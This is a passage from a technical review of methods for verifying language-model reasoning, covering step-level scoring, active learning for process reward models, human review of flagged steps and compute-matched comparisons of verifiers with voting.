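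Nobody can calculate these ratios directly for steps written in free text, so GLEAN uses a substitute. A language-model judge reads a guideline for the proposed diagnosis, the earlier steps and the current step. It answers YES or NO to whether the current step is appropriate and consistent with the guideline. The rating s is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. GLEAN then adds up the ratings in log-odds:

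S = Σₜ βᵀ⁻ᵗ · ln[sₜ/(1 − sₜ)],

where T is the number of steps. With β = 0.5, each step counts half as much as the one after it, because the agent takes its early steps with little information.

If the three steps in the example have ratings of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.95, their log-odds are 2.20, −0.85 and 2.94. The weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so S is 3.07. Read directly as log-odds, that would mean a probability of 0.96, but the judge's ratings are not reliable probabilities. A logistic regression therefore converts S into a calibrated one:

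P(right) = 1 / [1 + e^−(wS + b)].

With w = 0.6 and b = −0.8, for example, the probability is 0.74. GLEAN learns w and b from 100 labelled diagnoses, which are too few to determine them precisely, so it uses a Bayesian regression that averages the predictions from 2,000 plausible sets of values. The full system rates every step against three guidelines. It then adds up the steps' lowest ratings and their average ratings separately, which gives the regression two inputs.

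This approach requires S to rise steadily with the chance of being right. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 5,000 partly completed diagnoses. With a guideline, S was nearly linear in the log-odds of being right (R² = 0.943). Without one, the judge's ratings didn't significantly separate right diagnoses from wrong ones.

### Extra guidelines and rival diagnoses

GLEAN runs further checks when the entropy of its final probability is above a threshold, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.5. They don't state the unit. In natural units, the threshold would select probabilities between 0.20 and 0.80, and in bits it would select those between 0.11 and 0.89. The example's 0.74 qualifies either way, so the system does the following:

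1. It retrieves one more guideline for the proposed diagnosis and rates every step against it.
2. It retrieves guidelines for two rival diagnoses and rates every step against those too.
3. It corrects each original rating by subtracting 0.2 times the log-odds of the higher rival rating from the rating's own log-odds.
4. It recalculates S and puts it through the same regression.

The third stage matters because a sensible step may fit several diseases. Suppose the scan is rated 0.95 for diverticulitis and 0.90 for a rival disease. The corrected rating is 0.92, and with nothing else changed, the probability falls from 0.74 to 0.69. If the scan is rated only 0.10 for the rivals, the corrected rating is 0.97 and the probability rises to 0.79.

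The way the tests chose rival diagnoses may make this stage look more effective than it is. The rivals came from the agent's other diagnoses of patients with the same disease, so when the agent misdiagnosed a patient, they would often have included the right answer. In a hospital, nobody knows in advance which patients share a disease, so a system used there would need another source of rivals.

The uncertainty also selects whole diagnoses, not steps. Once a case qualifies, GLEAN rates all its steps again.

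### Separating the gains

Zhang and colleagues report AUROC, here for how well the scores rank right diagnoses above wrong ones, and the Brier score, which measures the probabilities themselves:

Brier score = average of (p − z)²,

where z is 1 if the diagnosis was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25.

Suppose two right diagnoses score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The right diagnosis scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong diagnosis, so the AUROC is 0.75. The Brier score is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04)/4 = 0.175. If the right diagnoses instead scored 0.99 and 0.96, and the wrong ones 0.97 and 0.92, the order and the AUROC would be the same, but the Brier score would rise to about 0.45 because both wrong diagnoses would score above 0.9.

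The table adds GLEAN's components one at a time, with Qwen2.5-7B as both agent and judge.

| Version | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the diagnosis alone | 0.650 | 0.380 |
| Model also sees the agent's steps | 0.694 | 0.372 |
| Model also sees a guideline | 0.794 | 0.270 |
| Model rates each step, and the system adds up the evidence | 0.855 | 0.237 |
| Regression calibrates the total | 0.857 | 0.155 |
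| Three guidelines instead of one | 0.914 | 0.118 |
| Further checks on uncertain diagnoses | 0.935 | 0.099 |
| Further checks on every diagnosis | 0.947 | 0.095 |

Active verification raised AUROC by 0.021 and lowered the Brier score by 0.019, about 7% of the total improvement on each measure. Guidelines contributed much more. With one guideline per diagnosis, replacing the full text with a short abstract lowered AUROC from 0.857 to 0.757. The paper's headline figures for active verification, an AUROC above 0.94 and a Brier score below 0.10, appear to come from the last row, where the system checks everything.

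Selecting the uncertain diagnoses for further checks seems to have worked better than selecting at random would have. The further checks raised the average number of model calls from 14.0 to 20.3 per diagnosis, which implies that about 45% of diagnoses received them. Because the Brier score is an average over cases, checking a random 45% should have lowered it to about 0.107, whereas checking the uncertain ones lowered it to 0.099. The further checks also increased token use by 70%, from 78,000 to 132,700 per diagnosis. The selective checks helped less with a larger agent model, Qwen3-30B, raising AUROC by 0.002 to 0.016 depending on the disease.

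When the system checked every diagnosis, the extra guideline and the rival checks helped the smaller model about equally, and using both worked best. With the larger model, the rival checks alone made the Brier score slightly worse.

In another main result, GLEAN raised average diagnostic accuracy for the two models from 55.6% to 77.5% by choosing the attempt it scored highest out of 16, using three guidelines and no active verification. Choosing the most common diagnosis among the 16 attempts gave 69.7%, so GLEAN's scores added about 8 points over voting.

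The probabilities may need recalibrating before use elsewhere. Half of the test diagnoses were correct by design. If 80% were correct in a particular hospital, the log-odds should be 1.39 higher for the same evidence, which would raise a probability of 0.74 to 0.92. Changing the agent also affected calibration. When the larger model judged the smaller one's diagnoses, AUROC was 0.920, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.117, compared with 0.042 when the smaller model judged its own.

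### Looking up knowledge only when the verifier abstains

A simpler trigger is an "unknown" verdict from the verifier. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) used this on multiple-choice medical questions in *Rethinking LLM Verification*. The model writes out its reasoning, then judges each option true, false or unknown from that reasoning alone. If any verdict is unknown, the system looks up the uncertain options in SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of medical terms, and judges all the options again.

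Rechecking with the dictionary raised the share of options GPT-5.5 judged correctly from 92.0% to 96.2% on 1,000 questions. In a test on 100 questions, rechecking without the dictionary raised it only from 91.8% to 92.0%, a change of one option. Ranjan and colleagues conclude that the gain came from the dictionary.

Their own counts make that less certain. GPT-5.5 answered "unknown" for 95 of the 3,996 options, and the second pass got 64 of those right, which accounts for only 1.6 points of the 4.2-point gain. The rest must have come from other options in the same questions, for which the system looked up nothing. The first pass also judged each option separately, while under the published instructions for the second pass, the model is told to compare the options and that exactly one is correct, so some of the gain may come from comparison. A cleaner test would repeat all the questions where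 the model had abstained, using the same instructions with and without the definitions.

### Choosing which solutions to label

Expert judgements are also needed to train verifiers, and uncertainty can help choose which examples to label. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, built ActPRM, a process reward model that selects its own training data. It has one shared network and up to 32 small scoring heads on top, each starting from different random values. For every step, the system calculates the mean and standard deviation of the heads' scores. A step is uncertain if either of these holds:

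- The mean is between 0.05 and 0.95, so the heads together aren't sure.
- The standard deviation is above 0.005, so the heads disagree.

ActPRM selects whole solutions for labelling, not single steps. If any step up to the first predicted error is uncertain, a stronger model, QwQ-32B, labels the solution's steps up to the first error it finds. The system discards the other solutions. In the fraction problem, step 5's score of 0.55 would send the whole solution for labelling. If every head had given step 5 a score of 0.02, after four steps that all scored 0.98, the system would have discarded the solution because none of those steps was uncertain.

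The main test was ProcessBench, in which a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on wrong solutions and accuracy on right ones. From a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM reached an F1 of 67.3% with half the labels, matching a model trained on all of them. It beat a random selection of the same number of solutions by 3.3%. Duan and colleagues compared 12 pairs of thresholds on ProcessBench itself and highlighted the best pair, which probably inflates the result. Most of the other pairs also beat random selection.

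They then applied the method to 1,061,763 new solutions. It kept 563,030 (53%) for labelling, although the abstract gives the share as 60%. The table compares the resulting models with others of the same size. PRMBench tests whether a verifier detects errors that researchers introduced into correct steps.

| Model | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5% | 65.5% |
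| Universal-PRM | 74.3% | – |
| ActPRM | 75.0% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained further on ActPRM's data | 76.0% | 66.7% |
| QwQ-32B, which supplied the labels | 81.6% | – |

Duan and colleagues checked whether the gain came only from a good pool by training separately on 256,000 solutions that ActPRM had selected and on 256,000 random ones. The selected set gave consistently better results.

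They also estimate that labelling ActPRM's data took only 20% as many tokens as labelling Universal-PRM's and 6% as many as labelling Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's. Most of the reduction came from using fewer tokens to label each solution. ActPRM used one response from the judge per solution, about 1,920 tokens, while Universal-PRM used four, and the Qwen model's developers also sampled eight continuations of every step. By the same estimates, labelling ActPRM's entire pool would have taken about 2.2 billion tokens, compared with 5.3 billion for Universal-PRM and 20.7 billion for the Qwen model. Labelling only selected solutions reduced ActPRM's total to 1.2 billion. The estimates leave out the computation needed to generate and score the solutions that ActPRM discarded.

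Later work applies selection to individual steps. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, take a solution known to be wrong and first examine the step where the generator's uncertainty rose most. They sample continuations from that step. If too few continuations reach the right answer, they label that step and all later steps as wrong. Otherwise, they try the step with the next-largest rise.

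On 1,500 solutions, this method checked 1,498 steps and used 40% fewer tokens than a binary search for the first error, which checked 3,144 steps. Models trained on the two methods' labels scored 40.3% and 40.7% on ProcessBench, respectively. The search can place the error too late, because continuations from any step after the real mistake will usually fail as well. That seems to have done little harm here, but both scores are far below ActPRM's.

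*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 565,096 solutions to problems that combine images and text. A process reward model trained on a random quarter of them performed only moderately worse than one trained on them all. A model trained on a selected tenth matched the one trained on the full set and did 4.1% better, in relative terms, than one trained on a random tenth. The most useful solutions for training had reliable labels and a mix of right and wrong steps. The method uses existing labels to select solutions, so it reduces training computation but not the work of labelling.

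Reducing the work needed for each label is an alternative to collecting fewer labels. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes labelling each step by how it changes the model's probabilities for the correct answer and for incorrect ones. This method cut labelling time and computation by more than 80% compared with sampling continuations. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) extends selective labelling to reinforcement learning, where the system chooses which labels to acquire while the model is still training.

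### Sending doubtful steps to people

No published study appears to have compared the errors human reviewers find when directed to selected reasoning steps with those found in an ordinary review. The closest evidence comes from studies of displays and from reviews of selected sentences.

In a study of GLEAN, three clinicians reviewed 50 diagnoses step by step, with the system's confidence and uncertainty scores beside each step, and marked the first error. They rated its overall usefulness as a verification tool 4.67 out of 5, and one commented that the scores "were useful to know where to review". But nobody reviewed the cases without the scores, so the study doesn't show whether the scores helped clinicians find more errors or work faster.

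*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes ReasonDiag, a display that marks suspect steps in red and traces which later steps depend on them. On 13 long solutions, ReasonDiag caught 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. A simple yes-or-no prompt to GPT-5 caught 66%, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Sixteen users rated ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, again without a comparison group.

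The layout of the reasoning can affect how many errors people detect, even without any selection. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen, 2025) found that people detected 85.6% of errors when they saw the reasoning as an interactive graph and 73.5% when they saw it as ordinary text.

In a controlled experiment, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs a chatbot's answers to eight hard medical questions, half of which it had answered wrongly. A group that saw an uncertainty score for each reasoning step was right 64.6% of the time, about the same as the 65.7% for a group that saw no scores. The scores also evidently discouraged people from checking elsewhere, since those who saw them clicked on source links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who didn't.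 The scores were the chatbot's own estimates, which are often overconfident, and the participants weren't experts, so better scores might help a specialist more.

Selecting which sentences people checked helped in a study at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used an AI fact-checker to rate 1,918 sentences from chatbot responses and passed the 280 it was least certain about to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time.

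| Who rates the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| People only, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI only | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's search results and evidence | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences that were difficult for it. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, so the gain on new sentences may be somewhat smaller.

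Showing reviewers the AI's verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much, while showing only its search results and quotations did not. As the reviewers gained experience, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. An operator would therefore need to keep testing reviewers with and without assistance.

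## Comparing with scoring and sampling at equal cost

A system that runs extra checks could have used the same computation to write more solutions, so a fair test gives the alternatives equal computation. Few tests of step checks do this fully. Qu measured the gains over beam search in verifier calls, and the 46% reduction in strong checks on Sudoku puzzles doesn't count the weak checks used to achieve it.

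### Counting the whole cost

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measure solving and checking in the same unit. If a model writes S solutions and then writes V checks of each one, the cost is

C = S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. One unit is the computation needed to write one solution. With S = 8, V = 32 and λ = 2, the cost is 8 × 65 = 520. The fair comparison is therefore with a vote among 520 solutions, not 8.

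The formula assumes that the same model writes and checks. If the verifier has four times as many parameters, λ should be about four times as large. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to read each solution before checking it.

A designer can cost selective step checks in the same way:

cost per solution = 1 + w + m·c,

where w is the cost of the weak scores, m is the average number of steps that get a strong check, and c is the cost of one strong check. Suppose the weak scores cost 0.02, the system checks 1.2 steps per solution on average, and each strong check costs half as much as writing a solution. The total is 1.62, so five solutions checked this way cost about as much as eight unchecked ones. Strong checks of all ten steps in a solution would bring its cost to 6. When the strong check is a specialist's time, the designer has to put a price on that time before making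 the comparison.

### Written-out checks against more solutions

In their main test, Singhi and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to solve 128 MATH problems. The verifier was the same model, fine-tuned on critiques by GPT-4o. It wrote a critique of each solution and gave a probability that the solution was correct. The system averaged each solution's probabilities over all its checks and chose the solution with the highest average.

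With 32 checks per solution, the system needed 8 times as much computation to match self-consistency, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. It matched self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions, but the checks took more computation than this saved. Self-consistency stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so when a very large amount of computation was available, it was better to use some of it for checks.

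| Model that solves and checks | Problems | Computation needed to match voting | Gain over voting's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to check | MATH | 8× | 3.8% at 128× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to check | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double at 256× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to check | MATH | 64× | 5.4% at 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to check | MATH | 4× | 1.7% at 64× |
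| QwQ-32B, prompted to check | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% at 16× |

Checking helped most on hard problems, beating voting by up to a relative 30% on the hardest level of MATH. The quality of the verifier also made a large difference. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B verifier needed up to 16 times less computation than the prompted one to reach the same accuracy. These multiples are approximate because Singhi and colleagues set λ from the maximum text lengths they allowed rather than the actual lengths.

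They also estimated how to divide a growing budget, C, between writing solutions and checking them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With 16 times the budget, a system should write about 4.9 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.9 times as often. The best number of solutions also grew faster than the best number of checks per solution for the other two models they fitted, though the exponents differed.

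A rule fitted to one set of models can fail on another. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested several fixed rules, including one adapted from these exponents, on mathematics, science and coding tasks. Each lost at least 2.5 points of accuracy in some setting compared with the best split of the budget.

Iyengar explains why with a formula for a system that samples N solutions and returns a random one from those the verifier accepts. Let p be the chance that a solution is right, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a right solution, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If every problem is equally hard, then

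accuracy = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ], with a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p).

With p = 0.4, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2, accuracy is 36% with one solution, 70% with four and 75% with eight. It can never exceed 75%, even though eight solutions have a 98% chance of including a correct one. Beyond eight solutions, the budget should go to a better verifier. With f = 0.02, the limit would be 97%, and adding solutions would remain useful for longer.

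Asking more judges doesn't always lower f. About a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges, so a majority vote would accept them more often than a single judge. Iyengar found that extra judges could make accepted answers less likely to be correct on MATH-500, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Iyengar proposes estimating these rates on a small labelled pilot, typically with 8 to 64 solutions per problem, before dividing the budget. On new problems, the split chosen this way came within 0.8 points of the best split in hindsight.

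### Cheap scores combined with a vote

Verifying solutions with written critiques takes a lot of computation. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) instead trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reads a solution once and returns a score. The solutions came from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Scoring 32 solutions took 2% of the computation needed to generate them, while having a 32-billion-parameter verifier write one check of each took about 155%.

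They combined the scores with voting in two ways. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach an answer. A penalised average takes the mean score for each answer and subtracts

0.5 × ln N / (n + 1),

where N is the number of solutions and n is the number that reached that answer. Suppose 20 of 32 solutions reach one answer with an average score of 0.60, and a single solution reaches another with a score of 0.95. The penalties are 0.08 and 0.87, so the common answer wins by 0.52 to 0.08. Best-of-N would have returned the other one.

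The table gives accuracy with 32 solutions per problem, except in the first row.

| Selection rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Penalised average | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

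The scores alone did worse than voting on all three mathematics sets. Weighting votes by the scores did better than plain voting on every set, by up to 5.1 points on AIME 2025, depending on the number of solutions. Since the weighting takes little extra computation, a weighted vote is a harder baseline for active verification to beat than a plain vote or best-of-N.

Montgomery and colleagues also report that low-compute scoring beats written-out verification on AIME 2025 by up to 15.3 points at a fixed budget, in this case 13.8 minutes per problem. According to their timings, that is just enough to write one solution and two critiques of it, so the written-out verifier apparently had no alternatives to choose from, while scoring could be used to choose among 16 solutions. At 15.7 minutes, when the written-out method had time for four solutions, the lead was only 2.8 points.

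When cost was measured in arithmetic operations, the lead was 6.1 points at a budget equal to about 8 solutions and 2.5 points at about 16. Written-out checks did better once the budget exceeded roughly 35 solutions, or 22.5 minutes. Singhi and colleagues likewise found that these checks need large budgets.

A fast scorer can also compare solutions with each other. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small verifier that reads the generator's hidden states for all the candidate answers together. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the verifier raised best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6% over strong baselines. It scored 16 candidates in 0.006 seconds, while a language model that wrote out a comparison took about 130 seconds. Another version stopped generation as soon as one answer scored above a threshold, and matched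 the baselines' accuracy in less than half the time.

### Agreement between different models

A system can also use its budget to get solutions from several models. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), each model solves the problem once without seeing the others' work, and the system returns the most common answer. Different models are less likely to agree on a wrong answer than repeated samples from one model. The average correlation between errors was 0.47 for models from different families and 0.68 for repeated samples of one model.

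Liu then had two models from the panel attempt every problem, and brought in the other two only when the first two disagreed. If the first two agreed, the system accepted their answer. This cascade was exactly as accurate as using all four models on every problem.

| Problems | One model, voting with the same number of calls | Two models | Cascade | Calls per problem in the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
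| GSM8K | 96.1% | 96.1% | 97.3% | 2.07 |
| MATH-500 | 91.8% | 92.0% | 95.6% | 2.22 |
| GPQA | 28.8% | 31.3% | 36.9% | 3.40 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 3.20 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 23.3% | 43.3% | 3.27 |

On MATH-500, the cascade made 44% fewer calls than the full panel would have. The reduction was much smaller on hard problems, where the first two models disagreed 60–70% of the time.

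The lead over voting is harder to interpret. A vote among two or three samples can't help much, and a call to one model may cost several times as much as a call to another. The single model was apparently Qwen3-235B, which was weak on AIME 2024. A vote among 12 solutions by DeepSeek-V3.2, another panel member, reached 63.3% on that set, so much of the cascade's 33-point lead probably comes from including better models. Each AIME set also has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Liu acknowledges that the panel doesn't beat its strongest member when the models differ greatly in ability, although a designer may not know in advance which member is strongest.

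Agreement can't reveal an error that every model makes. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer to an AIME problem, but they did on 3.0% of the GPQA questions and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. Like the system by Wan and colleagues, the cascade never checks unanimous answers further.

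### One stronger check when samples disagree

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, sampled four solutions from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. If the answers differed, a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, compared the solutions and chose one. It did best when it could reason freely instead of filling in a structured form the researchers had designed.

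| Problems | Majority vote | Stronger model chooses after disagreement | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.5% | 94.1% | 21% |
| MATH-500 | 56.4% | 66.0% | 49% |
| JEEBench | 24.0% | 36.7% | 69% |

JEEBench contains questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the problems in each set were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had helped validate, which could favour that model. However, the gains on the unaltered problems were similar. When the models used the structured form to check their own solutions, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.3 points.

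They explain the difference by calculating how much evidence is needed to overturn a vote. On the GSM8K development problems, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time (odds of 3.5 to 1), and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time (odds of about 0.11 to 1). To justify choosing the minority answer, a check must be about 32 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. The required ratio is 9.7 for a 2–1–1 split and anything above 1 for a tie. Using the form, gpt-oss-120b had a ratio of 47.5 on GSM8K, while the models checking themselves had only 1.6. A designer can measure this ratio on labelled problems before deciding whether to let a verifier overrule a vote.

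Agrawal and colleagues did not compare the method with a vote among more samples using the same amount of compute. The fourth sample added only 0.6 to 1.4 points, so extra samples would probably not have closed the gap. They also didn't measure how well gpt-oss-120b would have solved the unaltered problems itself, which is a more serious omission.

### Choosing an answer or solving the problem

A strong verifier may beat a vote because it can solve the problem itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates this ability from the ability to select an answer by running the verifier with and without the candidate answers. The tests used multiple-choice questions about videos, and Qwen3.5-27B attempted each question eight times.

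On TempCompass, a set of questions about changes over time, the verifier Muse Spark 1.1 chose the right answer from eight attempts 87.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a majority vote. But it did 1.1 points better when it answered the questions without seeing the attempts, so the system would have been more accurate, and used much less compute, without generating them.

On Video-Holmes, which requires more reasoning, the candidates did help. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 54.1% of the time alone and 62.0% when choosing among the candidates, compared with 58.9% for the vote. But it sometimes gave an answer that wasn't among the candidates. When those answers received no credit, its lead over voting was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Phi-3.5-V, a much weaker verifier, improved from 32.5% alone to 51.8% with the candidates but remained 7.1 points below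 the vote.

Liu's results show the same problem with using strong models only to choose among another model's solutions. A panel that included Claude Opus 4.8 could reach only 56.7% on AIME 2024 when it selected from Qwen3-235B's solutions, because the pool contained no correct solution to the other problems. When the panel members' own answers counted, accuracy was 90.0%.

### Step checks at equal cost

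These comparisons test checks of whole solutions, and the written-out and low-compute verifiers checked every solution, including those that looked safe. The results limit what a designer should expect from selective step checks, because they show how hard voting is to beat once the compute for every check is counted. But selective checking could still be worthwhile with a much smaller gain, since in the earlier example it used 1.62 units of compute per solution, compared with 65 for 32 written checks of the whole solution.

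There is less evidence on checking steps. *VERDICT* (2026) describes a method for checking steps in reasoning about images and text. Generating three candidate solutions took 3.0 times the computation of a single attempt, and checking the steps brought the total to 3.8 times. The method was 1.45 points more accurate than averaging the step scores with the same total computation. The other baselines used only the computation for generating candidates, so those comparisons weren't at equal computation. The equal-computation comparison tests how to combine judgements of steps and doesn't address how to choose which steps to check.

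*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that divides a solution into parts, proposes possible errors and tests each one. The compute estimate includes the tokens read and written at every stage. At every budget shown, up to 128,000 tokens per solution, the system did at least as well as judging the whole solution repeatedly. However, each result comes from the best setting found within the budget, which favours the new system because it had more settings to vary.

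Repeated judging can also be a poor baseline because it is sometimes easy to beat. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), a majority vote over repeated judgements lowered GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on one step-verification task from 76.3% to 32.0%, evidently because the model made the same mistake most of the time.

No published test appears to compare selective step checks with both a weighted vote and a longer first attempt while counting all the computation. Dip and colleagues came closest, but they checked whole answers rather than steps. They found that a longer first attempt did about as well as selective checking and used fewer tokens.

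### Models that already check their own work

Reasoning models often catch their own errors before they finish, which could make outside verifiers less useful. The available tests suggest that outside checks still help on hard problems, usually by a few points. For example, Singhi and colleagues found a 2.5% gain for the reasoning model QwQ-32B, though on a set of 30 problems that is less than one extra problem solved.

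Montgomery and colleagues' generator was also a reasoning model. They varied its reasoning limit from 0 to 16,000 tokens on AIME 2024, and combining scores with votes beat plain voting at every limit they tested. More self-checking within a solution therefore didn't make the outside scores redundant, at least for that model.

Outside checks help less when the generator is already reliable. On VRBench, another set of video questions, voting among Qwen3.5-27B's attempts gave the right answer 91% of the time, and letting GPT-5.6 Sol choose instead lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Checks with access to new evidence may help more, as VeriHarness did for Claude Opus 4.8 on office tasks.

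None of these tests isolates selective step checks on the strongest current models, whose remaining errors may be harder to catch.

### Reading a claim about cost

The table compares the main results. The gains are in different units and on different problems, so they don't rank the methods.

| Study | Gain | Baseline | Cost unit | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhi and colleagues | 3.8% on MATH, at 128 times the cost | Best result from voting | Computation, estimated from maximum lengths | Llama 3.1 8B |
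| Montgomery and colleagues | Up to 5.1 points on AIME 2025, at about 2% extra cost | Majority vote | Arithmetic operations | 32-billion-parameter reasoning model |
| Montgomery and colleagues | 15.3 points on AIME 2025, at 13.8 minutes | Written-out checks | Elapsed time | 32-billion-parameter reasoning model |
| Liu | 3.8 points on MATH-500 | One model's vote with the same number of calls | Model calls | Panel of up to four models |
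| Agrawal and colleagues | 9.6 points on MATH-500, at 49% extra cost | Majority vote among four | Tokens | Two models with 4 and 12 billion parameters |
| Kim and colleagues | Up to 6% in best-of-64 accuracy | Other cheap verifiers | Elapsed time | 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model |
| *VERDICT* | 1.45 points | Average of step scores | Multiples of one attempt | Multimodal models |

These questions help in judging whether a reported gain was worth its cost:

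1. Does the total include everything the verifier read and wrote, as well as rejected drafts and checks that changed nothing?
2. If the models differ in size or price, have the researchers converted tokens or calls into computation or money?
3. Did voting, a weighted vote and a longer first attempt get the same total budget?
4. How accurate is the verifier when it solves the problems itself?
5. Does the system beat one that checks the same number of steps chosen at random? Without that test, the gain may come from the checks and not from choosing where to use them.
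6. Does the gain hold at several budgets, or only where the baseline could afford one or two solutions?
7. How many right answers did the system spoil?
8. Did the researchers choose the thresholds and the number of samples on separate problems, and is the test large enough to detect the gain?
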